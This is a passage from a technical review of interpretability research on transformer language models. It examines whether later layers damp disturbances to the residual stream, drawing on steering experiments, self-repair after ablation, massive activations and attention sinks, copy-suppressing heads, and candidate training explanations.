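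Artificial states give the best reason to suspect something more. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built such states by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of them behaved like real states in a test of how sensitive the model's output was to disturbances, but the artificial states had no plateaus around them. So only states that the network itself produces seem to have this stability, which would make sense if training had taught it to correct small deviations from them. But the artificial states may instead lack plateaus because they imitate real ones poorly in some way.

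Researchers have already revised one conclusion in this area because of a weak control. Sparse autoencoder errors had seemed to change GPT-2's predictions far more than random vectors did. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim used a better set of random directions and found that the errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts, then separated the cases the model still answered correctly from those it got wrong. They moved the stream step by step from its clean value to its damaged one and compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was accurate for both groups. At the full distance, the error was much larger for the failures than for the successes, about four times as large in one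 comparison. In the failures, the damage may have pushed the stream over a boundary. But the model can repair this kind of damage using intact words elsewhere in the prompt, so success doesn't have to involve damping a vector.

### Why steering may need a large multiple

Researchers often have to make a steering vector several times larger before the model's behaviour changes. One proposed explanation is that the model corrects for a small vector, so the vector must be large enough to exceed that correction.

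Strong damping alone doesn't imply this. The table compares a network that always removes 80 per cent of an excess with one that can remove only up to a maximum amount.

| Units added | Left if later layers remove 80% | Left if they remove 80%, up to 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 8 | 32 |

If the behaviour changes once 4 units get through, the first network needs a dose of 20 units and the second needs 12. Both doses are several times larger than 4 units, but the first network's correction is never overwhelmed, since it weakens the effect by the same factor at every dose. The proposal concerns the second network, where any extra units get through in full once the correction reaches its ceiling.

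There are several reasons to expect damping to have a limit. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 can't put more than 100% of its attention on a word, adjacent-layer correction weakens when the added amount is very large, and a large enough change can push activations out of a stable region. Normalization also limits how much of a large excess shows up in a layer's input.

The multiples are weak evidence, however, because a multiple of 10 can be a tiny push in one layer and an enormous one in another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) notes that the raw lengths of steering vectors vary more than a hundredfold between layers. The paper therefore scales each vector to length 1 and measures the dose in standard deviations of the stream's natural variation along that vector, recalculated for every task. A dose of 2 is then a shift of two standard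 deviations in any layer or task.

Some of the large multiples seem to disappear when vectors are scaled to the size of each model's own activations. *Calibrating activation vectors using norm*, an informal post, scaled them this way and found that several models responded at a multiple of 1 and collapsed at 3. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which scales below 50 changed behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. The difference between 3 and 50 probably depends more on the units used than on how strongly the models counteract the vectors.

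A threshold in the output doesn't require correction either. When a model always picks its highest-scoring word, steering can raise another word's logit a long way without changing the text, until that word overtakes the leader. Detection behaves similarly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma model reported almost no injections at strengths below 1 and more than 90 per cent of them at 2. They had predicted a sharp rise of this kind from a simple model of a signal in noise, in which the signal is proportional to

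α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the strength and Σ describes how the stream normally varies. The formula has no term for damping. A push along a direction in which the stream hardly varies stands out at a low dose, and one along a direction that varies a lot has to be larger.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that researchers have found "anti-steerable" concepts, for which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Damping could only cause this reversal by overshooting, with a gain below −1. It seems more likely that the vector doesn't represent the concept properly on the inputs where this happens.

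A vector many times longer than the residual stream exceeds what a correction can offset and, after normalization, also drowns out the rest of the computation, including the parts that keep the text coherent. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, an ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B model gave incoherent answers 55 per cent of the time at a strength of 32.

It is plausible but unproven that a strong enough direction overwhelms the model's correction. Testing this requires plotting how much of the direction remains at a late layer against how much was added, rather than looking at the generated text. If the correction has a ceiling, the line will become steeper beyond it. If the line is straight and only the behaviour changes suddenly, the threshold lies in how the model turns its final residual stream into words.

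### Restarts in the generated text

A steered model sometimes stops partway through its answer and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain tasks such as calculating a probability, and boosted an unrelated feature at every generated token. They adjusted each boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, boosting a feature for body positions led Llama-3.3-70B to write about standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation of probability, although it still included an irrelevant law of optics.

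Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that responded differently when an answer fitted its prompt than when it belonged to another prompt. Setting 26 such features to zero cut the share of answers with repeated attempts by about 25 per cent, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Ablating random features with similar activity had no such effect. About half of the 26 are more active when the answer is *on* topic, so the group isn't dedicated to detecting steering.

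This restart is more like the chatbot correcting Sydney to Canberra than like damping, because it comes after the off-topic words have become part of the model's input. McKenzie and colleagues showed that those words are enough to cause a restart. They gave an unsteered model the opening of a steered answer as if it were the model's own, and let it continue. The model had no added vector to damp, yet it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the matching steered runs. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

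The ablation result also fits this. If the 26 features had been damping the boost within each pass, removing them should have made the first attempt worse. Instead, its average score rose from 26.3 to 27.4.

After the restart, the model stays largely on topic even though the boost continues at every token, which is harder to explain. Recent on-topic text helps. In 447 successful episodes, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, while the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Some response to the boost inside the network could contribute to the rest. However, the comparison favours the model's own text, because they selected episodes in which the later attempt had improved. The corrective words may also guide the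 model better than a generic opening.

When McKenzie and colleagues varied the boost, successful restarts were most common slightly below the usual strength, which would be an odd pattern for damping. Weaker boosts caused too little off-topic text to correct, and stronger ones made the output so repetitive that the model couldn't recover. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the rate of repeated attempts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

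A model that can report steering does not necessarily resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether their trained models could keep answering factual questions correctly while a vector pushed them towards a wrong answer. All five models did worse than before the training. Gemma 2 9B, which reported 90.8 per cent of injected concepts in the detection test, gave the targeted wrong answer 39.6 per cent of the time, up from 14.1 per cent. Part of the increase is because the untrained models often produced gibberish at high strengths, which didn't count as the wrong answer. Even so, the trained models had a usable internal signal that someone had changed their activations, and their later layers did not use it to cancel the change.

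## Strong activations that transformers keep or amplify

The largest activations in a transformer pass through most of the network almost unchanged, and deleting them ruins the model's predictions. They would shrink quickly if transformers damped activations simply for being large. Size alone therefore can't trigger damping, though damping may still act on other content.

### A few enormous values

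*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of these values. It defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, its stream holds about 40,000 values after a middle layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Gemma 3 can exceed 65,536, the limit of the common number format float16.

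In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral 7B has them at the first full stop, but they move to the start-of-text marker if one is added. The coordinates seem to depend on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, and their three largest coordinates had none in common.

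Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Massive activations | Perplexity, Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, Llama 2 13B | Average accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

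Setting the same number of typical values to zero did no harm. The models therefore depend on the massive activations, but not on how these activations vary between texts. The activations work as constants that the models store in the residual stream.

The second row is also evidence against a set point. Nearly all the later layers still had a chance to restore the missing values, and the model would have kept working if they had.

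### One layer writes the value and the rest carry it

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced a massive activation through Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the first token's activations are about as large as those of other tokens. In layer 7, the normalization before the MLP multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The first token's vector lies mostly on coordinates with large scales, so after normalization it is much longer than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP's weights then amplify a few directions in that vector, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

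When Shi and colleagues removed that normalization, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, large values appeared in the middle layers and then faded. So the MLP mainly creates and sustains the massive activation, while the normalization mainly determines its size.

The amplification is steeper than proportional. Suppose a coordinate's value x is large enough to dominate a gated neuron's input, and the neuron reads it with gate weight g and input weight u. If gx is positive, the neuron's activation is

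SiLU(gx) · ux ≈ g · u · x²

so doubling x quadruples the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate controls the effect in each of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one test sequence, while every other coordinate stayed below 2. They also fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest value to coordinate 894. The MLP then produced massive activations, but it did not when they moved that value to either of two other coordinates.

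This MLP's output grows disproportionately when its input is strong, which is the reverse of damping, although the output may not lie along the coordinate that triggered it. Depletion neurons can have the same quadratic response with the opposite sign.

Once written, a massive activation hardly changes. In Llama 2 7B, it stays nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. If each of the 28 layers after layer 2 erased 5 per cent of it, only 24 per cent would be left. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sublayers in between typically write values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation.

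Adjacent-layer correction also seems not to affect the tokens that carry these values. Patrawala and colleagues found none of it in Llama 3.1 8B at the beginning-of-text token, where the network's largest activations occur. Normalization may be part of the reason, because when a massive activation is present, the previous layer's output makes up only a small part of a sublayer's normalized input.

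### Cancellation near the output

Massive activations do disappear eventually. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or a few late sublayers cancel them by writing values of matching size and opposite sign to the same coordinates. These sublayers are the MLP of layer 31, out of 32, in Llama 2 7B and the MLPs of the last two layers in Qwen3 8B.

Shi and colleagues saw massive values reappear at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B but didn't explain them. These values may be part of this cancellation, since size alone doesn't distinguish a write that cancels a massive activation from one that creates a new one.

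The late MLP clearly opposes the massive activation, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report no dose-response test, in which the activation is made larger or smaller. The arithmetic of normalization suggests that the MLP's write would barely change. Suppose the MLP reads the activation as a share of the token's total length and writes in proportion to the square of that share, roughly as they describe for Llama 2 7B. If the activation is normally 2,500 and the rest of the token's stream has length 50, the share is already close to 1, and moderate changes in the activation hardly affect it.

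| Massive activation | Share that the MLP reads | MLP writes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 0.9992 | −2,497 | −1,247 |
| 2,500 | 0.9998 | −2,500 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.99995 | −2,501 | 2,499 |

The MLP in this example detects whether a massive activation is present but not how large it is. Doubling the activation leaves almost all of the increase in place, so the feedback gain is close to 0.

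The actual cancellation may be more precise than a fixed write. Across 100 texts, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averages about 2,560, with a standard deviation of 141. A fixed write would therefore leave errors of about 141, which researchers could look for after layer 31. If the errors are much smaller, the MLP's output must depend on the activation's size, perhaps through how much normalization has shrunk the other coordinates.

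The timing suggests that networks cancel these values when attention no longer uses them. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that use ordinary attention in only some layers and a fixed-size memory in the others. When the ordinary attention layers are far apart, the massive activation rises just before each one and falls afterwards. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they traced a single coordinate and found that layer 11 wrote the large value. Layer 12 used the token carrying it as a target for attention and wrote an opposite value that removed most of it.

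In small models trained with a single ordinary attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with the layer. In models with more than one such layer, the value persisted between them, much as it does in a standard transformer.

Su and colleagues also intervened in six trained hybrid models. Deleting the four largest coordinates of the first token before each ordinary attention layer cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Much of the damage remained when they froze the normalization factor, so the large values do more than shrink the other coordinates through normalization. Keeping the values high between attention layers, where they normally fall, raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3 to 37.1 per cent. So at least in these models, the cancellation between attention layers wasn't protecting the model from values that were too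 large.

### Somewhere for spare attention to go

Massive activations are useful mainly because they support attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little relevant content. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so when no earlier token has anything useful for the head to copy, the weight goes to a sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a massive activation makes the first token suitable for this. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention sublayer applies a fixed linear transformation to it. The early ones push it towards the direction that the amplifying MLP detects. In the models they tested, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary develop a massive activation when placed first.

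Normalization then turns the token into nearly the same vector in every text, because a few huge coordinates make up almost all of its length. A head scores a token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token. The sink's key is almost constant, so a head can learn queries that reliably match it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that heads also copy nearly the same vector from these tokens at every position. A head that attends to the sink therefore adds a roughly constant vector, regardless of the rest of the text.

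Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped three coordinates that hold massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and the attention sink disappeared. Li also measured how much differences between tokens could grow temporarily if the model applied one head's attention pattern repeatedly. Clamping raised a lower bound on that growth from 1.4 to 7.4, so by this measure the massive activations had been helping to damp it. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, produce sinks and this kind of damping in other ways.

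A sink can be stronger than is ideal. Shi and colleagues weakened it in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by zeroing the first token's coordinates with the largest normalization scales before the attention step. Zeroing 10 per cent of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five benchmarks only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent, and zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. The same change without further training gave no improvement on most benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the coordinates with the largest activations rather than the largest normalization scales cut accuracy on one set of science questions from 86.7 to 29.1 per cent.

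### Models that don't need them

A network can do without massive activations if its design provides another way to do the same job. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token. The model trained equally well and developed no massive activations.

Gated attention is a more common remedy. It multiplies the output of attention by a number computed from the current token's stream, so the model can shut off a head instead of sending its attention to a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared gating with other changes by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

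| Design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate computed from the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Learned gate that ignores the text | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Extra normalization of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function that squashes each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
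| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Only the gate that responds to the current stream removes most of the massive activations and most of the sinks. The two changes to normalization shrink the massive activations but keep the sinks, so sinks don't require extreme values. In the last row, the largest activation is ten times the standard model's, yet perplexity is no worse. That would be hard to explain if damping in the forward pass held these values near some harmless maximum.

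Other experiments also found that gating shrinks the largest activations, but their results on attention sinks are less consistent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating cut the largest activation in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters from 17,536 to 378. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites an experiment in which a gate placed just after the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30 per cent of the attention. In the hybrid models of Su and colleagues, gating shrank the massive activations without eliminating them, and the pattern also persists in Qwen3.5, which has such gates.

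Some large values may serve no purpose. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) studied MLPs that square their activations and found that clipping the resulting spikes didn't worsen the loss. *Mind the Spike* (2026) removed the direction that triggers spikes at image tokens from one MLP's input. On images that an attack had altered to induce spikes, this eliminated the induced spikes in five of eight models without changing accuracy. The networks hadn't suppressed these apparently useless spikes themselves, which is further evidence against a general tendency to damp large activations.

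Training seems to regulate the size of massive activations, but over many weight updates rather than within one forward pass. In an experiment reported in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, researchers removed or doubled the weights that write a massive activation in a model with 51 million parameters, then trained the model for another 200 to 300 steps. Training rebuilt the activation when it had been removed and reduced it when it had been made too strong. Training removed 73 per cent of the excess length when the researchers enlarged one coordinate and 71 per cent when they enlarged 16 together, so the response depends on the total length of the token's vector rather than on one special coordinate.

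That length may help partly by reducing gradients during training. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there, and a longer residual-stream vector shrinks those gradients as they pass back through normalization. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes a control experiment in which changing only the gradients suppressed massive activations but left substantial sinks. A trained model can still depend on activations that first grew for this reason.

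### Concept signals that get stronger

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but transformers can also amplify strong signals about content. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studies directions for concepts such as "animal" or "joy". It measures each token's activation as the dot product of the token's vector with the concept's direction. Many tokens that belong to a concept have activations no higher than those of unrelated tokens, but a few, which the paper calls SuperActivators, have clearly higher ones.

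Their explanation starts with an attention head that both reads and writes the concept's direction. If sᵢ is the activation of token i, the head changes it to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of γsᵢsⱼ. The constants γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept. A token with a high activation attends more to other tokens with high activations, so it receives a larger addition. For two tokens whose activations differ by Δ, the new difference is

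Δ′ = (1 + λγV) · Δ

where V is an attention-weighted variance of the activations, averaged over the range between the two tokens. If λ and γ are positive, every gap grows.

The gaps between the highest activations grow fastest only if the activations, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. Suppose λ is 0.5 and eight tokens have an activation of 0, one has 1 and one has 2. The gap between 0 and 1 and the gap between 1 and 2 both start at 1.

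| γ | New gap between the tokens at 0 and 1 | New gap between the tokens at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.16 |

At the lower value of γ, the strongest token pulls away from the rest. At the higher value, the two strong tokens both attend mostly to the strongest one and receive nearly the same addition, so the gap between them grows less. Repeated amplification has an effect similar to raising γ, because larger activations also sharpen attention. Goldberg and colleagues therefore expect strong tokens to separate from the rest at first and become relatively more equal later. They argue that real networks have too few layers to reach the second stage, and that noise delays it further. The prediction also requires the concept signal to be strong enough relative to the noise.

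Amplification in this model follows mostly from the assumption that λ is positive, so the model does little to explain it. If a head read a direction and wrote its opposite, λ would be negative, and for moderate values the same formula would shrink the gaps. The equation also leaves out normalization, which limits how much of a large activation a head can read. However, Goldberg and colleagues found heads with positive alignment for every concept in every model they studied. Removing those heads shrank the gap between the strongest tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did.

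Measurements of the activations fit the early stage of this account. On a set of labelled images, the share of concept tokens with stronger activations than 98 per cent of unrelated tokens grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, at about 40 per cent on average. The strongest tokens are also the most reliable. On one set of photographs, using only these tokens to detect concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the next best method, asking the model directly.

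Llama-3.2-11B-Vision belongs to the Llama 3 family, in which neighbouring layers regularly reverse part of each other's output. Amplification and damping can therefore occur in closely related models, and possibly in the same one. A layer also cancels some strong directions in the previous layer's contribution and increases others by about half. To predict what will happen to a strong direction, researchers need to know which later heads and neurons read it and whether they write it back with the same sign.

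## Why training might produce damping

Any damping in a standard transformer must come from training, but it isn't obvious why training would produce it. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects a model from a kind of damage that never occurs in ordinary use, which looks like a waste of parameters. The explanations researchers have offered also address different effects. An explanation of why neighbouring layers oppose each other may not explain why some heads lower the model's confidence, or why a model repairs itself after an ablation.

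### Candidates that the next layer removes

Under Patrawala and colleagues' propose-and-reject hypothesis, one layer writes candidate features, and the next uses attention to gather more context before removing those that don't fit. In their example, the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would remove the first two.

The layer that writes the candidates also has attention, so it could in principle gather the context. But all the neurons in an MLP sublayer work from the same input at the same time, so the output of a neuron that writes "thousand" can't depend on the output of another that writes "million". Only a later sublayer can read both.

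If the hypothesis is right, the next layer should cancel some features and keep others, and which ones it cancels should depend on the text. The Jacobian results fit the first part of this prediction, since the next layer cancels some strong directions and reinforces others. The timing also fits, because the next layer does most of the erasing. Patrawala and colleagues note that if layers erased content only to free up space, any later layer could do it, after several others had used the content. Erasing it right away makes sense if the content is wrong and does harm while it remains.

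The evidence that the choice depends on the text is weaker. Fernando and Guitchounts found widespread shrinking even when each layer processed one token alone, which means much of the damping can't come from comparing candidates with other tokens. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers eliminate hypotheses step by step across their layers. This is only a loose parallel, because a network can eliminate a hypothesis without subtracting a vector that the previous layer has just written.

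Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test propose-and-reject. They suggest labelling what each correction removes. In the number example, an experimenter could shorten "1,808,202" to "808,202" and check whether the next layer now removes "million" and keeps "thousand".

### Layers that cannot measure the stream

Normalization removes the stream's length from a sublayer's input, so the sublayer must write the same vector to a short stream as to a long one that points the same way. A perpendicular contribution of length 20 makes up about 10 per cent of the total length when added to a stream of length 200, but 37 per cent when added to a stream of length 50.

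Patrawala and colleagues suggest that training could favour layers that write too much to the residual stream, because a small contribution would be lost when the stream's norm is large. The next layer could then correct the excess. But that layer has the same problem, because its normalized input doesn't show how many units to subtract.

An overshoot of this kind would affect a whole contribution equally, so the correction should shrink all of it, but the next layer reinforces some directions. The correction should also be weaker in designs that make the stream's length more predictable. However, Gemma 2, which normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, shows a more pronounced correction than Gemma 1. OLMo 2 normalizes the output instead of the input and still shows the correction.

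OLMo 2 is an imperfect counterexample. Its sublayers receive the stream at full size, but normalizing their output largely fixes its length, so they still can't write a much longer vector when the stream is long. GPT-2 is a better counterexample. It normalizes its sublayers' inputs, which removes information about the stream's length, but it has no consistent adjacent-layer correction. Lacking this information might contribute to the effect in some models, but it isn't enough to produce it.

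### Each layer as a step towards a better prediction

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, which each layer improves a little. Repair would then be a side effect, because later layers would reduce whatever error an ablation left behind.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this in residual networks, the image classifiers from which transformers take their additive design. Let hⱼ be the stream before block j and Fⱼ(hⱼ) the vector that the block adds. If each addition is small, the final loss is approximately

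Loss(h₁) + ⟨F₁(h₁), ∇Loss(h₁)⟩ + ⟨F₂(h₂), ∇Loss(h₂)⟩ + …

where ∇Loss is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the total, so it pushes each dot product below zero. Each block then tends to move the stream in a direction that lowers the loss.

A layer that moves the residual stream against the loss gradient could create a set point. Suppose the loss is lowest when the stream contains 7 units of French and rises as ½(a − 7)², where a is the amount present. The gradient is then a − 7. A layer that adds −0.5 times this gradient adds 3.5 units when the stream contains none and subtracts 6.5 when it contains 20. Its feedback gain is −0.5 and its target is 7.

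But the approximation doesn't require damping. It describes what a block adds to the streams it receives in training, not how that addition changes when someone disturbs them. A layer could satisfy the condition by adding the same helpful vector every time, and its gain would be 0.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found the predicted negative cosine between output and gradient in every block of their image networks, most strongly in the later ones. In two of their four designs, the first few blocks changed the stream by up to twice its length, and removing them badly damaged accuracy. Later blocks made small changes, which corrected many images that the network had been narrowly misclassifying. So even in these networks, refinement describes the later blocks better than the early ones.

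Rushing and Nanda propose that in language models, the residual stream carries a signal that some task still needs doing. The first head able to do the task would do it and write a signal that it is finished, so later heads would not repeat it. If someone removed the first head, the original signal would remain and a later head would do the task.

The self-repressing heads fit this version. When Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 Medium head's own output to its input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also fit, since they sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. They also begin copying when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which lacks everything the layers in between write, including any signal that the task is finished.

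Other heads don't fit iterative inference well. Some reinforce themselves when they receive their own output, and heads that perform basic tasks, such as tracking the previous token, don't seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda also point to circuits in which different heads perform different steps, which a chain of similar refinements would not need. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats specialized circuits and iterative inference as compatible, and cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. The argument is partly circular if iterative inference is also meant to explain self-repair.

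A more independent test is to run some layers extra times. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeatedly applied a block of layers to the same stream, without further training, and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. Layers that refine a draft could produce those gains. However, the method blends the old and new states to keep the process stable, so the layers don't settle at a target when repeated without blending.

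### The cost of overconfidence

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the token that comes next. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the token the model rates more likely is correct 90 per cent of the time.

| Probability given to the favourite | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
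| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

Suppose a model's favourite next word is right 90 per cent of the time. Raising its probability from 90 to 99 per cent reduces the loss by about 0.1 when the word is right and increases it by 2.3 when it is wrong, so the change lowers the average loss only if the word is right more than 96 per cent of the time. If earlier components have raised the word's logit too far, a later component that lowers it therefore reduces the average loss. A component that raised the logit whenever the probability was below 90 per cent would also reduce the average loss, so the loss rewards moving the logit towards a target from either side.

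McDougall and colleagues list this as one possible reason for copy-suppressing heads, and the effect of L10H7 on calibration supports it. But the argument explains only why the model's final confidence should be right. Training could get the same result by weakening the copying heads, unless the correct amount of copying depends on information available only in later layers.

They also suggest that suppression corrects naive copying. Repeating a word from earlier in the text is a useful first guess, so a model could learn to do it indiscriminately and only later learn when not to. Another possibility is that suppressing heads cancel a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which tends to make the model predict the current token again. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have a weaker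 form of copy suppression.

L10H7 often fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but this doesn't separate the three ideas because each could explain it. These words have short unembedding vectors, so the model may predict them less confidently and may also be less prone to repeat them when they are the current token. Seeing "the" once is also no reason to expect it again soon, so a model wouldn't learn to copy it naively.

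Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested part of the naive-copying idea by following Pythia models through training. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early in training, the models began to prefer the name that appears twice. The 160M model chose correctly only 32 per cent of the time at step 2,000 of 143,000, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Nine other training runs of that model size also dropped below chance.

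Copying heads helped to cause the errors. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeated, the correct name's logit rose by 0.18 to 0.80 relative to the repeated name's in four models. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model was hardly working early in training, and gave that name's second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention. Its role grew as accuracy recovered. In the three official models, transplanting the mature suppressing head's weights into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the eventual improvement from training.

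Copying came before suppression, as the naive-copying idea predicts, and a model that had copying but not suppression made the expected mistake. This order doesn't prove that copying caused the suppressing head to form. Also, the suppressing head lowers the wrong name's score, whereas L10H7 lowers the correct name's score in similar sentences, so the two heads may have different origins. A stronger test would be to prevent the copying heads from forming and check whether the suppressing head still appears.

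### Dropout and redundancy

Training with dropout, which randomly deletes activations, should favor networks with redundant components. That would explain the backup heads in GPT-2, but Chinchilla 7B also compensates for deleted components, and it was trained without dropout.

Adjacent-layer correction seems to have the opposite relationship with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3, which lack the correction, both have dropout after their attention and MLP sublayers. Dropout could plausibly discourage the correction by making it unreliable. Suppose one layer writes 10 units too many along some coordinate and the next subtracts them. If dropout removes each write 10 per cent of the time, then in 9 per cent of cases it removes the correction but not the excess, leaving all 10 units (ignoring the rescaling that dropout applies to surviving values). The model avoids this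 risk if the first layer writes the right amount.

This comparison involves only two families, which differ from the others in many ways. We also can't tell from a dropout step in a model's design what rate its developers used in training. Training the same model with and without dropout would show whether dropout is responsible. The existing results suggest that self-repair and adjacent-layer correction need separate explanations, since GPT-2 has only self-repair.

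McGrath and colleagues offer a variant that doesn't need artificial dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network with backup components will lose less performance. They call this "natural dropout" and describe it as conjecture. It would explain how self-repair could help during training but be useless afterwards, but they don't show that components break often enough to matter.

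Lad and colleagues suggest that redundancy comes from the residual design, which lets much of the computation pass through short paths that skip most layers. Training may then build an ensemble of shallow networks, none of which depends heavily on a single path. Such an ensemble should tolerate missing layers, but it need not damp overactive components, since no path has to react when another is lost or doubled.

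### Noise from crowded features

If a model stores more features than its stream has dimensions (superposition), a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. Two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, so 100 other features active at strength 1 would disturb the reading by about √100/64, or 0.16. If 25 layers each added that much independent noise and none removed it, the total would reach about 0.78, nearly as much as a feature active at strength 1.

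Later layers therefore have a reason to clean up small errors. The theory predicts that they should reduce disturbances in arbitrary directions more than disturbances along real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by turning the stream towards two candidate features separately and then towards mixtures of them. They fitted the network's response to a disturbance v with a function of

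w₁|⟨f₁, v⟩|ᵖ + w₂|⟨f₂, v⟩|ᵖ

where f₁ and f₂ are the two directions and the weights w allow for different sensitivities. At p = 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either alone. Above 2, the mixture has less effect, which means that the individual directions are special to the network.

Concept directions gave a p of about 2.3 across six models from different families. Features from a sparse autoencoder also gave values above 2, while random directions stayed close to 2. The same method gave a p above 2 in a toy network with known features, and the value fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from those features.

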